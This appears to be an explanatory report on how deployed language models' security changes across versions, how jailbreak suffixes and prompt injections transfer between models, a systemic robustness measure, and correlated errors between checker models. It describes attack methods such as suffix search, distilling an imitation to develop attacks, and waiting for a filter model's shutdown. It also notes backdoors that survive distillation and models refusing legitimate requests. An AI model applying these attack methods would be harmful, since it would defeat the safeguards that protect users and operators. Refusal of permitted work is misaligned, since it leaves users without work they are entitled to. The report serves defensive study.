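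Even an exact version name may not be enough. People often run open-weight models in a compressed form, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. In the secret-key test, one compressed copy of CodeLlama leaked the key in 15% of attempts, while a copy from another source, compressed to the same nominal precision, leaked it in 58%. The uncompressed model leaked it in 18% to 19%.

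Changing a model's settings can also alter the behaviour a defence was tested on. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, retrained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked it about unrelated matters, such as whether it would accept more resources than it needed. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, it seemed unaffected even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers grew steadily worse as the share of harmful advice increased. Operators often reduce reasoning to save money, which could expose a problem that their tests missed.

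Test results also depend on where the model is used and what safeguards surround it. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts without extra safeguards and 2.09% with them. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's chat site, where a system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. A bank that has built an assistant through the API would therefore learn little about how that assistant handles such requests by testing the chat site.

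Refusals may also depend on the user's account. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as a possible risk. If a security team's test attacks get its account flagged, the team could see more refusals than an attacker who has not been flagged.

### Repeating the tests after an upgrade

A model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so a developer first needs to know how much variation is normal. Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same version. Chen and colleagues did something similar in 2023 with an opinion survey. When asked the same questions again, GPT-3.5's March version changed 2.8% of its answers and the June version changed 7.0%. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers differed, so the update had changed the model's behaviour.

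Small changes are harder to confirm. Suppose an attack succeeds 4 times in 1,000 attempts on the old version and 9 times in 1,000 on the new one. The rate has more than doubled, but if the two versions were equally secure, the 13 successes would still split at least this unevenly about 27% of the time by chance. Even if 100 independent attempts all fail, the developer can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3%. At a 3% rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed about 30 times.

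Most of the random variation in Kaplan's tests came from the tested models, not from the model that judged their answers. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore usually gain more from asking more questions than from paying for a better judge. Writing new questions helps more than rewording one question many times, because answers to the reworded versions tend to agree.

Comparing the versions attack by attack is also better than comparing only their totals. On a medical exam in the 2023 study, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. An assistant could likewise block 96 of 100 attacks after an upgrade, up from 95, even though three attacks that used to fail now work.

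A low attack rate can have causes other than good security. *INFUSE* recorded a rate of 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but warns against treating this as robustness because a spending limit cut the runs short. Tests of an updated model should also include harmless requests. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Those extra refusals would weaken a malware scanner that lets files through when the model refuses to check them.

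### The price of staying on an old version

Pinning a version gives developers time to do all this. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists *Model Version Drift* in its catalogue of threats to AI services. It warns that an update can make a system insecure because the assumptions behind its tests no longer hold. It recommends pinning a tested version and running adversarial tests before a system goes into use.

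But a pinned version also stays the same for attackers, who can keep using a jailbreak or an invented package name for as long as the version is in service. Pinning also may not keep the rest of the system fixed, because the supplier can change the filters around a model without changing the model.

It is uncertain whether upgrading a model would stop attacks prepared against the old one. In the Gemma study, only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks that produced harmful content from one generation also worked on another. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) found much higher transfer when it tried prompt injections from a public contest, unchanged, on models the contest had not used. The attack success rate was 47% for GPT-5 mini and 22% for GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning.

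The difference may arise because the Gemma attacks evolved against a single model and came to depend on its peculiarities, while people wrote the contest attacks to get past several defences. The Gemma attacks also tried to obtain harmful content, whereas the contest attacks tried to make a model act on a planted email. The contest is the closer comparison for a product that reads email, and its results suggest that an upgrade alone won't make old attacks useless.

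A sensible compromise is to pin each version but start testing its successor as soon as it appears. The developer can then test both against the same attacks and switch when the new one passes. Waiting until the old version is about to be retired loses most of the benefit of pinning.

### When a supplier retires a version

Customers of hosted models can't stay on one version indefinitely. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster timetable. It may retire preview models with about two weeks' notice. GPT-5 and o3 are due to shut down on 11 December 2026, six months after the announcement. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are due to follow on 14 January 2027, which OpenAI announced only three months ahead.

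Anthropic's *Model deprecations* commits the company to at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it shut the model down on 30 November. The dates may differ for customers who use Claude through Amazon or Google, because some of those services set their own schedules. Anthropic advises customers on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves and not wait for an email.

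*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) reports that Google replaced the available version of Gemini 2.5 Pro twice while the paper's test of whether models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas was being designed. The last of the three versions attempted harmful persuasion much less often, by about 50 percentage points on some of the most extreme topics. This was an improvement, but it meant that any results from the first version were out of date within months.

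Requests to a retired model fail after its shutdown date. A chat assistant that relies on the model stops working, but if a filter relies on it and the system fails open, the system lets everything through. Shutdown dates are public, so an attacker who knows which model a filter uses can wait for the shutdown to attack.

The people who have to replace a model may not be the ones who tested the original system. Make, a service for building automated workflows, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they chose another model. Choosing a new model from a menu restores the workflow, but doesn't show whether the workflow still resists the attacks it resisted with the old model.

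Some defences can't be transferred to a new model. When OpenAI retires a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples). From 6 January 2027, even existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs through its self-service platform. A company that fine-tuned a model to refuse certain requests will need another method or supplier.

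Retesting can also require new tools. OpenAI scheduled Evals, its testing service, to shut down on 30 November 2026, eleven days before GPT-5's retirement. Anthropic's newest API version no longer accepts the temperature setting, which many testers set to zero to make answers more repeatable. A developer who kept the old tests may have to repair them before running them on the replacement model. In some cases OpenAI will sell dedicated capacity that keeps a retired model running for longer, which gives developers more time to retest but also keeps a model that attackers already know in use.

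## How few attacks break a whole group of models

An attack made against one model can also work against another, which is called transfer. A company may switch to another supplier's model because its current model was retired or an attacker found a way past its refusals. If the old attacks transfer, they will work on the new model too, even if the company expected the switch to stop them.

### Altered images

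Researchers first studied transfer in image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture. Many of the altered pictures also fooled classifiers with a different design, and even classifiers trained on a separate set of pictures.

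Transfer rates varied widely. In one test on handwritten digits, pictures altered to fool a small neural network fooled a slightly larger one 6.6% of the time, while pictures altered to fool the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. Random noise stronger than these alterations caused neither network to make a mistake, so the altered pictures weren't just harder to read.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used transfer to attack commercial classifiers they couldn't inspect. They sent 800 queries to a classifier hosted by Amazon and trained a simple substitute on its answers. They then altered inputs until the substitute misclassified them and sent those inputs to Amazon's classifier, which got 96.19% of them wrong. The same method produced an error rate of 88.94% on a classifier hosted by Google.

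The researchers also had five types of digit classifier vote on each picture. Pictures made to fool just one of the five led the vote to the wrong digit in up to 44.14% of cases.

An attacker may not need a separate change for each picture. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) reports small changes that each fooled a classifier on most pictures and also worked well on other networks.

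### Suffixes that worked on commercial models

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) did something similar with text in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program searched for a suffix, a short string of near-nonsense that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request so that the model starts its answer by agreeing. The program ran on the freely available models Vicuna and Guanaco. It looked for a suffix that worked on several models and 25 requests at once, so that the result wouldn't depend on the peculiarities of one model or request.

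The researchers then tried the suffixes on commercial models, using 388 new requests. The table gives the attack success rate, which here is the share of requests that the model tried to fulfil.

| Model | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
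| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

An attacker with four suffixes can try them in turn, so the last column is the best guide to the danger. The figures for PaLM 2, a Google model, aren't quite comparable with the rest because the researchers let it answer eight times and counted the attack as a success if any answer complied.

All of these models are now obsolete. Zou and colleagues also told the companies about the suffixes before publishing, and expected the suffixes to stop working. But the method showed that someone who can't see inside a commercial model can develop an attack on a free one and have a fair chance of it working on the commercial model.

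### Where transfer fails

Later tests found much less transfer. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, used the same search method on 13 open models. They repeated part of the 2023 experiment and got similar results, then tried a wider range of models and measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful answers compared with the plain request.

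The results depended on how developers had trained the models to refuse. Six of the models had been through preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Suffixes made against Vicuna and Guanaco barely raised the rate of harmful answers from these six. Suffixes made against the smaller of two Llama 2 models did not work on the larger, and even suffixes made directly against the larger raised its rate by only 4 percentage points on average. Two other attack methods also transferred poorly.

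The remaining models had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers. They refused many harmful requests that had no suffix, so they looked safe, but adding a suffix broke them easily. Some of the transfer in earlier studies may therefore reflect weak targets as much as any similarity between the models. A buyer also can't judge a model's resistance by checking that it refuses a few harmful requests.

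Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, 2025) found that suffixes made against a Llama model worked better on a less resistant Qwen model than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. An attacker who wants to reach many models may therefore do better to start with a resistant one.

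Weak automatic judges make transfer look more common than it is. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) report in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that these judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even when it contains nothing useful.

### Why different models share a weakness

One explanation is that models learn from similar data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that image classifiers rely on patterns that help predict the right label but are fragile and mean nothing to people. Two classifiers trained on similar pictures can learn the same patterns, and an attacker who disturbs those patterns will fool both. Language models also share much of their training text, which may be why five of them invented the same 104 package names.

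The learning method may also contribute. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that neural networks respond nearly linearly to small changes, which lets many tiny changes to a picture add up to a large effect and leaves networks with different designs vulnerable to the same kind of change.

Angell and colleagues compared how language models represent prompts internally. A model turns each prompt it reads into a long list of numbers called a representation. The researchers gave 10,000 harmless prompts to 20 open models and, for each prompt, found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly. They then calculated how much two models' sets of similar prompts overlapped, using the same Jaccard measure that Churilov used for package names.

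The researchers compared these overlaps in representations with the results of giving every model 10,329 jailbreak prompts, ten times each. No pair with high overlap had weak transfer. Some pairs with low overlap also shared many weaknesses, so dissimilar representations don't guarantee protection.

Ball and colleagues studied the part of the representation most closely connected with refusal. They averaged a model's representations of harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

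v = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

The result, v, is known as the refusal direction. Earlier research had found that adding it to a model's internal state makes the model refuse harmless requests, while removing it makes refusals of harmful requests less likely. The effect of a suffix can then be measured as a push away from refusal:

push = a · v − a′ · v

Here a is the representation of the plain request, a′ is that of the same request with the suffix, and the dot is the dot product, which measures how far one list of numbers points along the other.

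Using 10,000 suffixes for each of four models, the researchers found that suffixes were more likely to work on other requests and models if they pushed requests further from the refusal direction. Requests that were less aligned with that direction to begin with were easier to attack. Whether a new request resembled the one the suffix was made for hardly mattered. If safety training gives several models a similar way of recognising harmful requests, a suffix that disrupts this recognition in one model could plausibly disrupt it in the others.

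### Learning from another model's answers

Developers can also make models more alike through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It is a cheap way to improve a small model. Zou and colleagues suspected that distillation had helped their attack, since Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. They suggested testing this by distilling other commercial models and checking whether attacks on those models worked better.

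Angell and colleagues ran a test of this kind on three pairs of open models. In each pair, they trained the student on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. Because such training can weaken a model's refusals, they also included 5,120 refusals that the student had generated. The training data contained none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

The student's representations still became more like the teacher's. In one pair, the overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked well on the student succeeded more often on the teacher after the training than before.

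An attacker could do the same with a commercial model by paying for answers to ordinary questions, training an imitation on them, and studying it in private. The supplier would see no harmful requests until the attacker used the finished attack. The experiment also suggests that two student models trained by the same teacher could become more like each other, though the researchers measured only the similarity between student and teacher.

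### Counting the attacks a group needs

A transfer rate describes what happens when somebody takes an attack from one model to another. Many attackers can afford to prepare several attacks, and they would want to know how many it takes to break most of the models in use. In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues proposed a measure of this called systemic adversarial robustness, or SAR. It is the smallest number of distinct attacks that breaks a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the size of the group:

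SAR(c) = (1/M) × min { |V| : |⋃ C(v)| ≥ cM }

M is the number of models, and c is the coverage, the share of models that the attacker wants to break. V is a set of attacks, |V| is the number of attacks in it, and C(v) is the set of models that attack v breaks. The symbol ⋃ means the union of those sets, so a model counts once even if several attacks break it. For language models, the researchers calculate SAR separately for each harmful request and average the results.

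Suppose an attacker can break every model in two groups of eight. In one group, a single attack breaks all eight models, so SAR at full coverage is 1/8, or 0.125. In the other, each attack works on only one model, so the attacker needs eight attacks and SAR is 8/8, or 1. Testing each model on its own would give both groups the same attack success rate, 100%.

Most real groups would fall between these cases. If the eight models formed two families of four, and a different attack broke each family, SAR would be 2/8, or 0.25.

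SAR also depends on the coverage. An attacker would need four attacks to break only half of the models in the group with no shared weaknesses, giving a SAR of 0.5. The researchers therefore report SAR at several levels of coverage.

SAR is especially relevant when an attacker doesn't know which model a product uses. If the group of possible models has a low SAR, the attacker can try a few prepared attacks in turn without identifying the model first. If every model needs its own attack, the attacker has to make more attempts, and the product's operator is more likely to notice.

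### A search that overestimates the number

Nobody can list every possible attack on a language model, so the researchers estimate SAR with a greedy method. A program searches for one attack that breaks as many models in the group as possible, sets the broken models aside, and repeats the search on the rest until it reaches the chosen coverage. If searching for an attack on all the remaining models together breaks none of them, the program tries them one at a time.

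Each attack may break only some of the models in a group, so finding the fewest attacks that together break them all is a version of the set cover problem in computer science. Finding the exact minimum is impractical for large groups. A simpler method is to repeatedly pick the attack that breaks the most remaining models, but this can overestimate the number of attacks needed.

Suppose there are six models and three possible attacks:

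- Attack A breaks models 1, 2 and 3.
- Attack B breaks models 4, 5 and 6.
- Attack C breaks models 2, 3, 4 and 5.

The greedy method starts with C because it breaks the most models. It then needs A for model 1 and B for model 6, making three attacks, although A and B alone would have been enough. The method therefore estimates SAR as 3/6 when the true value is 2/6.

The program may also fail to find a broad attack that exists. Both kinds of error make the estimate too high. It can't be too low, because the program has already shown that the attacks it found are enough. The researchers prove that

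k* ≤ k̂ ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) k*

where k* is the true minimum, k̂ is the estimate and τ is the number of models to break. The term α describes the quality of the search. If α is 0.5, each attack found breaks at least half as many of the remaining models as the best possible attack would. For all eight models in a group, a perfect search (α = 1) could overestimate the number by a factor of up to about 3.1. With α at 0.5, the factor could be about 5.2.

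In practice, nobody knows α exactly. A high estimate is poor evidence that a group is safe, because a better search might find a smaller set of attacks that breaks the whole group. Comparisons are also difficult, because if the estimate falls after developers retrain the group, the models could have gained shared weaknesses, or the search program could have become better at finding attacks that were always possible.

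### Groups of digit classifiers

The researchers first tried their measure on three groups of 20 handwritten-digit classifiers. The classifiers in the least varied group had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values. Those in the middle group also differed in how they were trained, and those in the most varied group had different designs as well.

When attacks could change each pixel by at most 5% of the range from black to white, breaking the most varied group took substantially more distinct attacks than breaking either of the other two. That group kept an advantage when attacks could make larger changes.

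This result fits the argument about monoculture, but the groups differed in more than their variety. Sixteen of the 20 classifiers in the most varied group were convolutional networks, a design well suited to pictures, and the other groups had none. The most varied group was also the most accurate. Some of its advantage could have come from models that were individually harder to break. Testing a group of 20 near-identical convolutional networks would have helped separate the effect of variety from that of individual robustness.

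In another experiment, the researchers trained the most varied group on 240,000 images of digits labelled by a single teacher. After this training, an attacker needed far fewer attacks to break 85% of the group, though attacks on individual classifiers succeeded about as often as before. This is the paper's clearest evidence that models can acquire shared weaknesses without becoming easier to attack individually.

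It is less clear that the teacher was responsible. The students also all trained on the same pictures, whereas before, each had trained on its own variation of the training data. The teacher scored 99.5% on its own accuracy test, so most of its labels were probably correct. Training the same students on the pictures' true labels might have made the group just as easy to attack.

### Groups of language models

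For language models, the researchers collected harmful requests and used a program to search for text that would make several models comply. A language model judged whether each answer was harmful. The teachers were DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

Ten small models, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Their SAR at 85% coverage fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness, the share of attacks on single models that fail, fell by 5.3%. SAR had dropped significantly by 5% of the way through the training data, while individual robustness had not until 15%.

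These percentages are hard to compare because the two measures respond differently to the same change. Breaking 85% of ten models means breaking nine, so SAR depends heavily on the models that resist longest. If training weakened a couple of those, SAR could fall sharply while the average for the whole group changed much less.

The researchers also tested larger models in groups of six and eight. They trained each group on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, then on Claude Opus's. The table shows the average number of attacks needed for each harmful request. The figures for half of each group are the published SAR multiplied by the size of the group.

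| Models to break | Original group | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6 of 6 | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| 3 of 6 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| All 8 of 8 | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| 4 of 8 | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

Both groups shared many weaknesses even before this training, when an attacker needed only one or two attacks on average to break half the models in either group. That isn't surprising for the group of six, since five were Qwen models. The group of eight came from five developers, so its result is better evidence about whether buying from different suppliers helps.

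Training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs then reduced the number of attacks needed to break all eight models by about a quarter but had little effect on the number for the group of six. Training on Claude's outputs cut the number for the group of six by a further 44%, but the number for all eight by only 6%. These results don't show which teacher passes on more weaknesses, because every model learned from DeepSeek-R1 first and had received more total training by the end of the Claude stage.

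The paper is inconsistent about which version of Claude Opus it used. The abstract and main results name Opus 4.6, but the introduction and appendix describe models that other people had trained on outputs "attributed to" Opus 4.5. These may be two experiments, since the appendix has a separate chart for the Opus 4.5 models, but the paper never says so clearly. That chart compares the original models' results on 25 harmful requests with their descendants' results on a separately chosen set of 22.

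The number of requests behind the main results is also uncertain. The results table lists 100 requests from the HarmBench collection, but the settings for the same search method list 25 from another collection, AdvBench.

### Whether the shared teacher caused the fall

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues conclude that distillation from a shared model makes shared vulnerabilities worse. But further training can weaken a model's refusals, whoever wrote the training data. Angell and colleagues added refusals to their training data for this reason, while the SAR paper doesn't describe any such precaution.

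The counting method makes this a serious problem. If a model complies with the plain harmful request, the researchers count it as broken without any attack. In the group of eight where every model needs its own attack, further training could leave four models willing to answer the plain request. The attacker would then need four attacks instead of eight, so SAR would fall from 1 to 0.5, even though no attack would work on more models than before.

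Models that resist every attack cause a related difficulty. The researchers' definition sets SAR to 1 if the program can't reach the chosen coverage. Suppose one attack breaks seven of eight models and nothing breaks the last. SAR at full coverage is 1, even though seven models share a weakness. If further training makes the last model easy to break with an attack of its own, SAR drops to 0.25, and again the models have gained no new weakness in common. (Some of the paper's charts seem to use a gentler rule, which adds one attack for each model left unbroken. Under that rule, SAR in this example would be 0.25 both before and after.)

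Lower coverage reduces the influence of the most resistant models. In the group of six, SAR fell by a total of 46.9% at full coverage but only 17.2% at half coverage. Much of the fall at full coverage may have come from a few resistant models becoming weaker. The smaller fall at half coverage could also be because the number of attacks needed to break half the group was already close to one and had little room to fall. In the group of eight, SAR fell by a total of about 30% at both levels, which fits better with a change across the whole group.

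Another difficulty is that the original models in the group of six were base models, according to the appendix. Base models predict text and have had no safety training. A base model may fail to give a harmful answer because it doesn't reliably answer requests. Training on a teacher's outputs would teach it to answer, so the comparison partly measures a change in usefulness. The original models in the group of eight are a better test because they had already learned to follow instructions or reason step by step.

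The paper lacks a fairly simple comparison with copies of the same models, trained for the same length of time but each with a different teacher. If the models that shared a teacher became easier to break with shared attacks than these copies did, the shared teacher would be the likely cause. The paper also lacks a third set, trained on text that no model wrote, which would show the effect of further training alone.

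Research on backdoors comes closer to the right design. A backdoor is a hidden trigger trained into a model to make it misbehave. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) planted backdoors in teacher models and measured how strongly the triggers affected their students. Students of a clean teacher scored about 10% on this measure, or about 20% when the training material was mathematics. Students of the backdoored teachers scored much higher, even with training material that the attacker had not planned for.

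This shows that a student can inherit a weakness from its teacher, but the researchers designed these backdoors to survive distillation. An accidental weakness might be less likely to survive.

Together with the experiment by Angell and colleagues, these results make it plausible that students of one teacher share some of its weaknesses. The SAR experiments add evidence that groups of models became easier to break together after training on the same outputs. They don't show how much of the change came from sharing a teacher, so figures such as the 44% fall don't measure how much distillation itself weakened the models.

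### From test groups to products in use

The main search method requires the probability each model assigns to every possible token. An attacker can get these probabilities from an open-weight model but usually can't get all of them from a hosted one. The search also allowed up to 60,000 queries. The researchers report the same trends with a method that uses only the models' written answers, but the judge's scores guide that search, so it may partly learn to satisfy the judge.

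The researchers also don't report checking the judge's decisions against those of people. Ball and colleagues checked a different judge and found that it agreed with people 98.65% of the time. Errors by the judge would matter less if they were equally common before and after the training, but a model that has learned to reason at length may produce answers that are harder to classify.

The experiments tested models without the filters and permissions that a product would add, so an attack that makes eight models answer a harmful request won't necessarily make eight banking assistants reveal another customer's balance.

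SAR also gives every model equal weight, while an attacker cares how many products use each one. Suppose 60% of products use the same one of eight models. A single attack on that model would reach most products, even if the eight models shared no weaknesses and SAR at full coverage were 1. Weighting each model by its use would make SAR more informative for a regulator or an insurer, but would require usage figures that suppliers rarely publish.

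A company choosing a backup supplier can test the new model with the attacks that broke its current one, as it would test an upgrade. It should also ask the new model's developer which other models' outputs were used in training. The developer may not know, particularly if it started from an open-weight model that somebody else had already trained. If the model gives a competitor's name as its own, it may have been trained on that competitor's outputs.

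Inherited weaknesses would also be hard to repair. If a supplier fixes a flaw in a teacher model, students that have already learned from it don't change. Each student's developer would have to discover the flaw and retrain the student.

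## Whether a second model catches what the first one misses

The usual advice to a company that depends on one model is to use another as well. A second model can check the first one's work, so a malicious file gets through only if both miss it. Or the company can spread its requests over several suppliers, so a failure at one affects only part of the business.

Both remedies work only if the models fail in different cases. A company can't assume that they do, because five models invented the same 104 package names, and a few distinct attacks broke most of the model groups in the SAR experiments.

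### The arithmetic of two checks

Imagine two scanners that each miss 10% of malicious files. If their misses are independent, a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, and both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they always miss the same files, both miss 10% and the second scanner adds nothing. For two models with the same miss rate p, the general formula is

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

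Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two models' misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The first term is the rate at which both models would miss if they were independent, and the second is the increase from errors that coincide more often than chance would explain. With a correlation of 0.5, both scanners miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| Correlation between misses | Files that both models miss | Misses compared with one model |
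|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 times fewer |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 5.3 times fewer |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 3.1 times fewer |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.8 times fewer |
| 1 | 10% | No change |

Correlation between two models' misses increases the rate at which both miss a file by a larger factor when misses are rare. If each model misses one file in a thousand and their misses are independent, both will miss one file in a million. A correlation of 0.1 raises that to about 101 in a million.

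### Cases that are hard for everyone

Two models can make correlated errors even if neither has learned from the other, because some cases are hard for any model. Suppose that 90% of malicious files are easy and each scanner misses 5% of them, while 10% are hard and each scanner misses 55% of them. Each scanner then misses 10% of malicious files overall. If their misses are independent within each group, 3.25% of malicious files get past both scanners, compared with 1% if their misses were independent across all files.

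That average holds only for the usual mixture of files. An attacker can send only hard ones, and both scanners will then miss about 30%. A company that tests its scanners on a typical sample of malware could therefore greatly overestimate the protection it gets from the second.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same reasoning to models that write code and models that check it, using a formula from earlier research on software reliability:

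P(flaw escapes) = E[b(x)] × E[t(x)] + Cov(b(x), t(x))

In this formula, b(x) is the chance that the first model writes a flaw on task x, and t(x) is the chance that the checker misses it. E is the average over all tasks. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the checker tends to miss flaws on the same tasks where the first model tends to write them.

Ghanem argues that a second model is more likely to miss the first one's flaws if both learned from the same insecure code, because those flaws will resemble the code it was trained on. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% were vulnerable and that the models made broadly the same errors. A checker from another supplier will have been trained differently, but probably on much of the same public code.

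A company can measure this for its own pair of models by dividing the checker's miss rate on the first model's flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. If the checker misses 50% of the first model's flaws but only 20% of the others, the ratio is 2.5. A ratio of 1 means the two fail independently. Nobody has yet measured whether models that build, defend and attack the same software all fail together, and Ghanem presents the idea that they do as a hypothesis.

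### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers had the same hope for ordinary programs long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. The method is most reliable if the programs fail independently, and in 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do.

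Students at two American universities, each working alone from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of those inputs. The programmers had made similar mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

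The published counts also show how much a small correlation can matter. An average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. Two programs chosen at random both failed on about 13, whereas independent programs would have done so on fewer than one. By the formula above, a correlation of about 0.02 is enough to explain the difference.

Algirdas Avižienis, who had developed N-version programming, and his colleagues objected that the experiment had not followed the method's strict development rules, which they thought would have prevented many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested the assumption of independence, not the whole method. Their data also gives the method some support. A majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed about 19 times less often than one program alone. The extra versions helped, but multiplying their failure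 rates would have badly overestimated the system's reliability.

Ghanem reports that two 2026 papers repeated the experiment with coding agents instead of students, and that both found substantial shared failure.

### When two models give the same wrong answer

The largest study of shared errors in language models is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 350 models. The researchers used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

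| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both erred | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The expected figure is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten possible answers, while those on Helm have four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random.

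The 60% measures error agreement, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. People sometimes misread it as the chance that both models are wrong. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. They could both be wrong on only 10 questions and give the same wrong answer on 6 of them, or both be wrong on 90 and give the same wrong answer on 54. Error agreement is 60% either way, but the models make a much worse pair in the second case. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures error agreement and joint failure separately. Joint failure is the share of questions both models get wrong, out of those that at least one gets wrong. It is 5% in the first case and 82% in the second.

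Joint failure matters for a malware scanner because the only way to be wrong about a malicious file is to call it safe. Error agreement matters when there are many possible answers. For example, a developer has a reason to look more closely if two models recommend different packages for the same job, but comparing the recommendations won't expose the error if both models invent the same package.

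Random choice is also a low baseline. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people answering independently would also agree more than a third of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Some of the official answers are also mistaken, and two models that both gave the true answer to one of those questions would be counted as sharing an error.

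In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers compared some of the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, their differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human raters, because an unusual human rating would make every model appear wrong in the same direction.

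### Why the best models are the hardest to combine

Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predicted agreement. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same architecture. On Helm, it was 2.2 points higher for two models from the same company. In the résumé test, the effect of sharing a company was too small to distinguish from chance.

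Accuracy was a stronger predictor on Helm. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models did. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for which company made each model and, on Hugging Face, for architecture and size as well.

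A company choosing a checker will want one of the best models available. Such a model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are more likely to match those of other leading models. Errors in the official answers may explain part of this pattern, because they make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent mistakes.

Some models were similar for no apparent reason. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, but Kim and colleagues found no public statement of a relationship between the two models. A customer who bought one to check the other would have gained almost no extra protection.

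The researchers also measured what happens when one model grades another. The grader marks an answer correct if it matches the grader's own, so it approves wrong answers it would have given itself. Graders consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. They underrated models that were more accurate, sometimes rejecting their correct answers.

A more accurate checker that shares some of the first model's mistakes may be more useful than a less accurate one that makes different mistakes. In simulated hiring markets, employers found the best applicants when they used the latest model from each of five companies, even though those models had more correlated errors than randomly chosen ones.

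All of these results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and none of the tests involved an attacker.

### When every model fails at once

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on questions with answers that a program could check. Among 15 of the models, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. The formula above uses the same measure of correlation.

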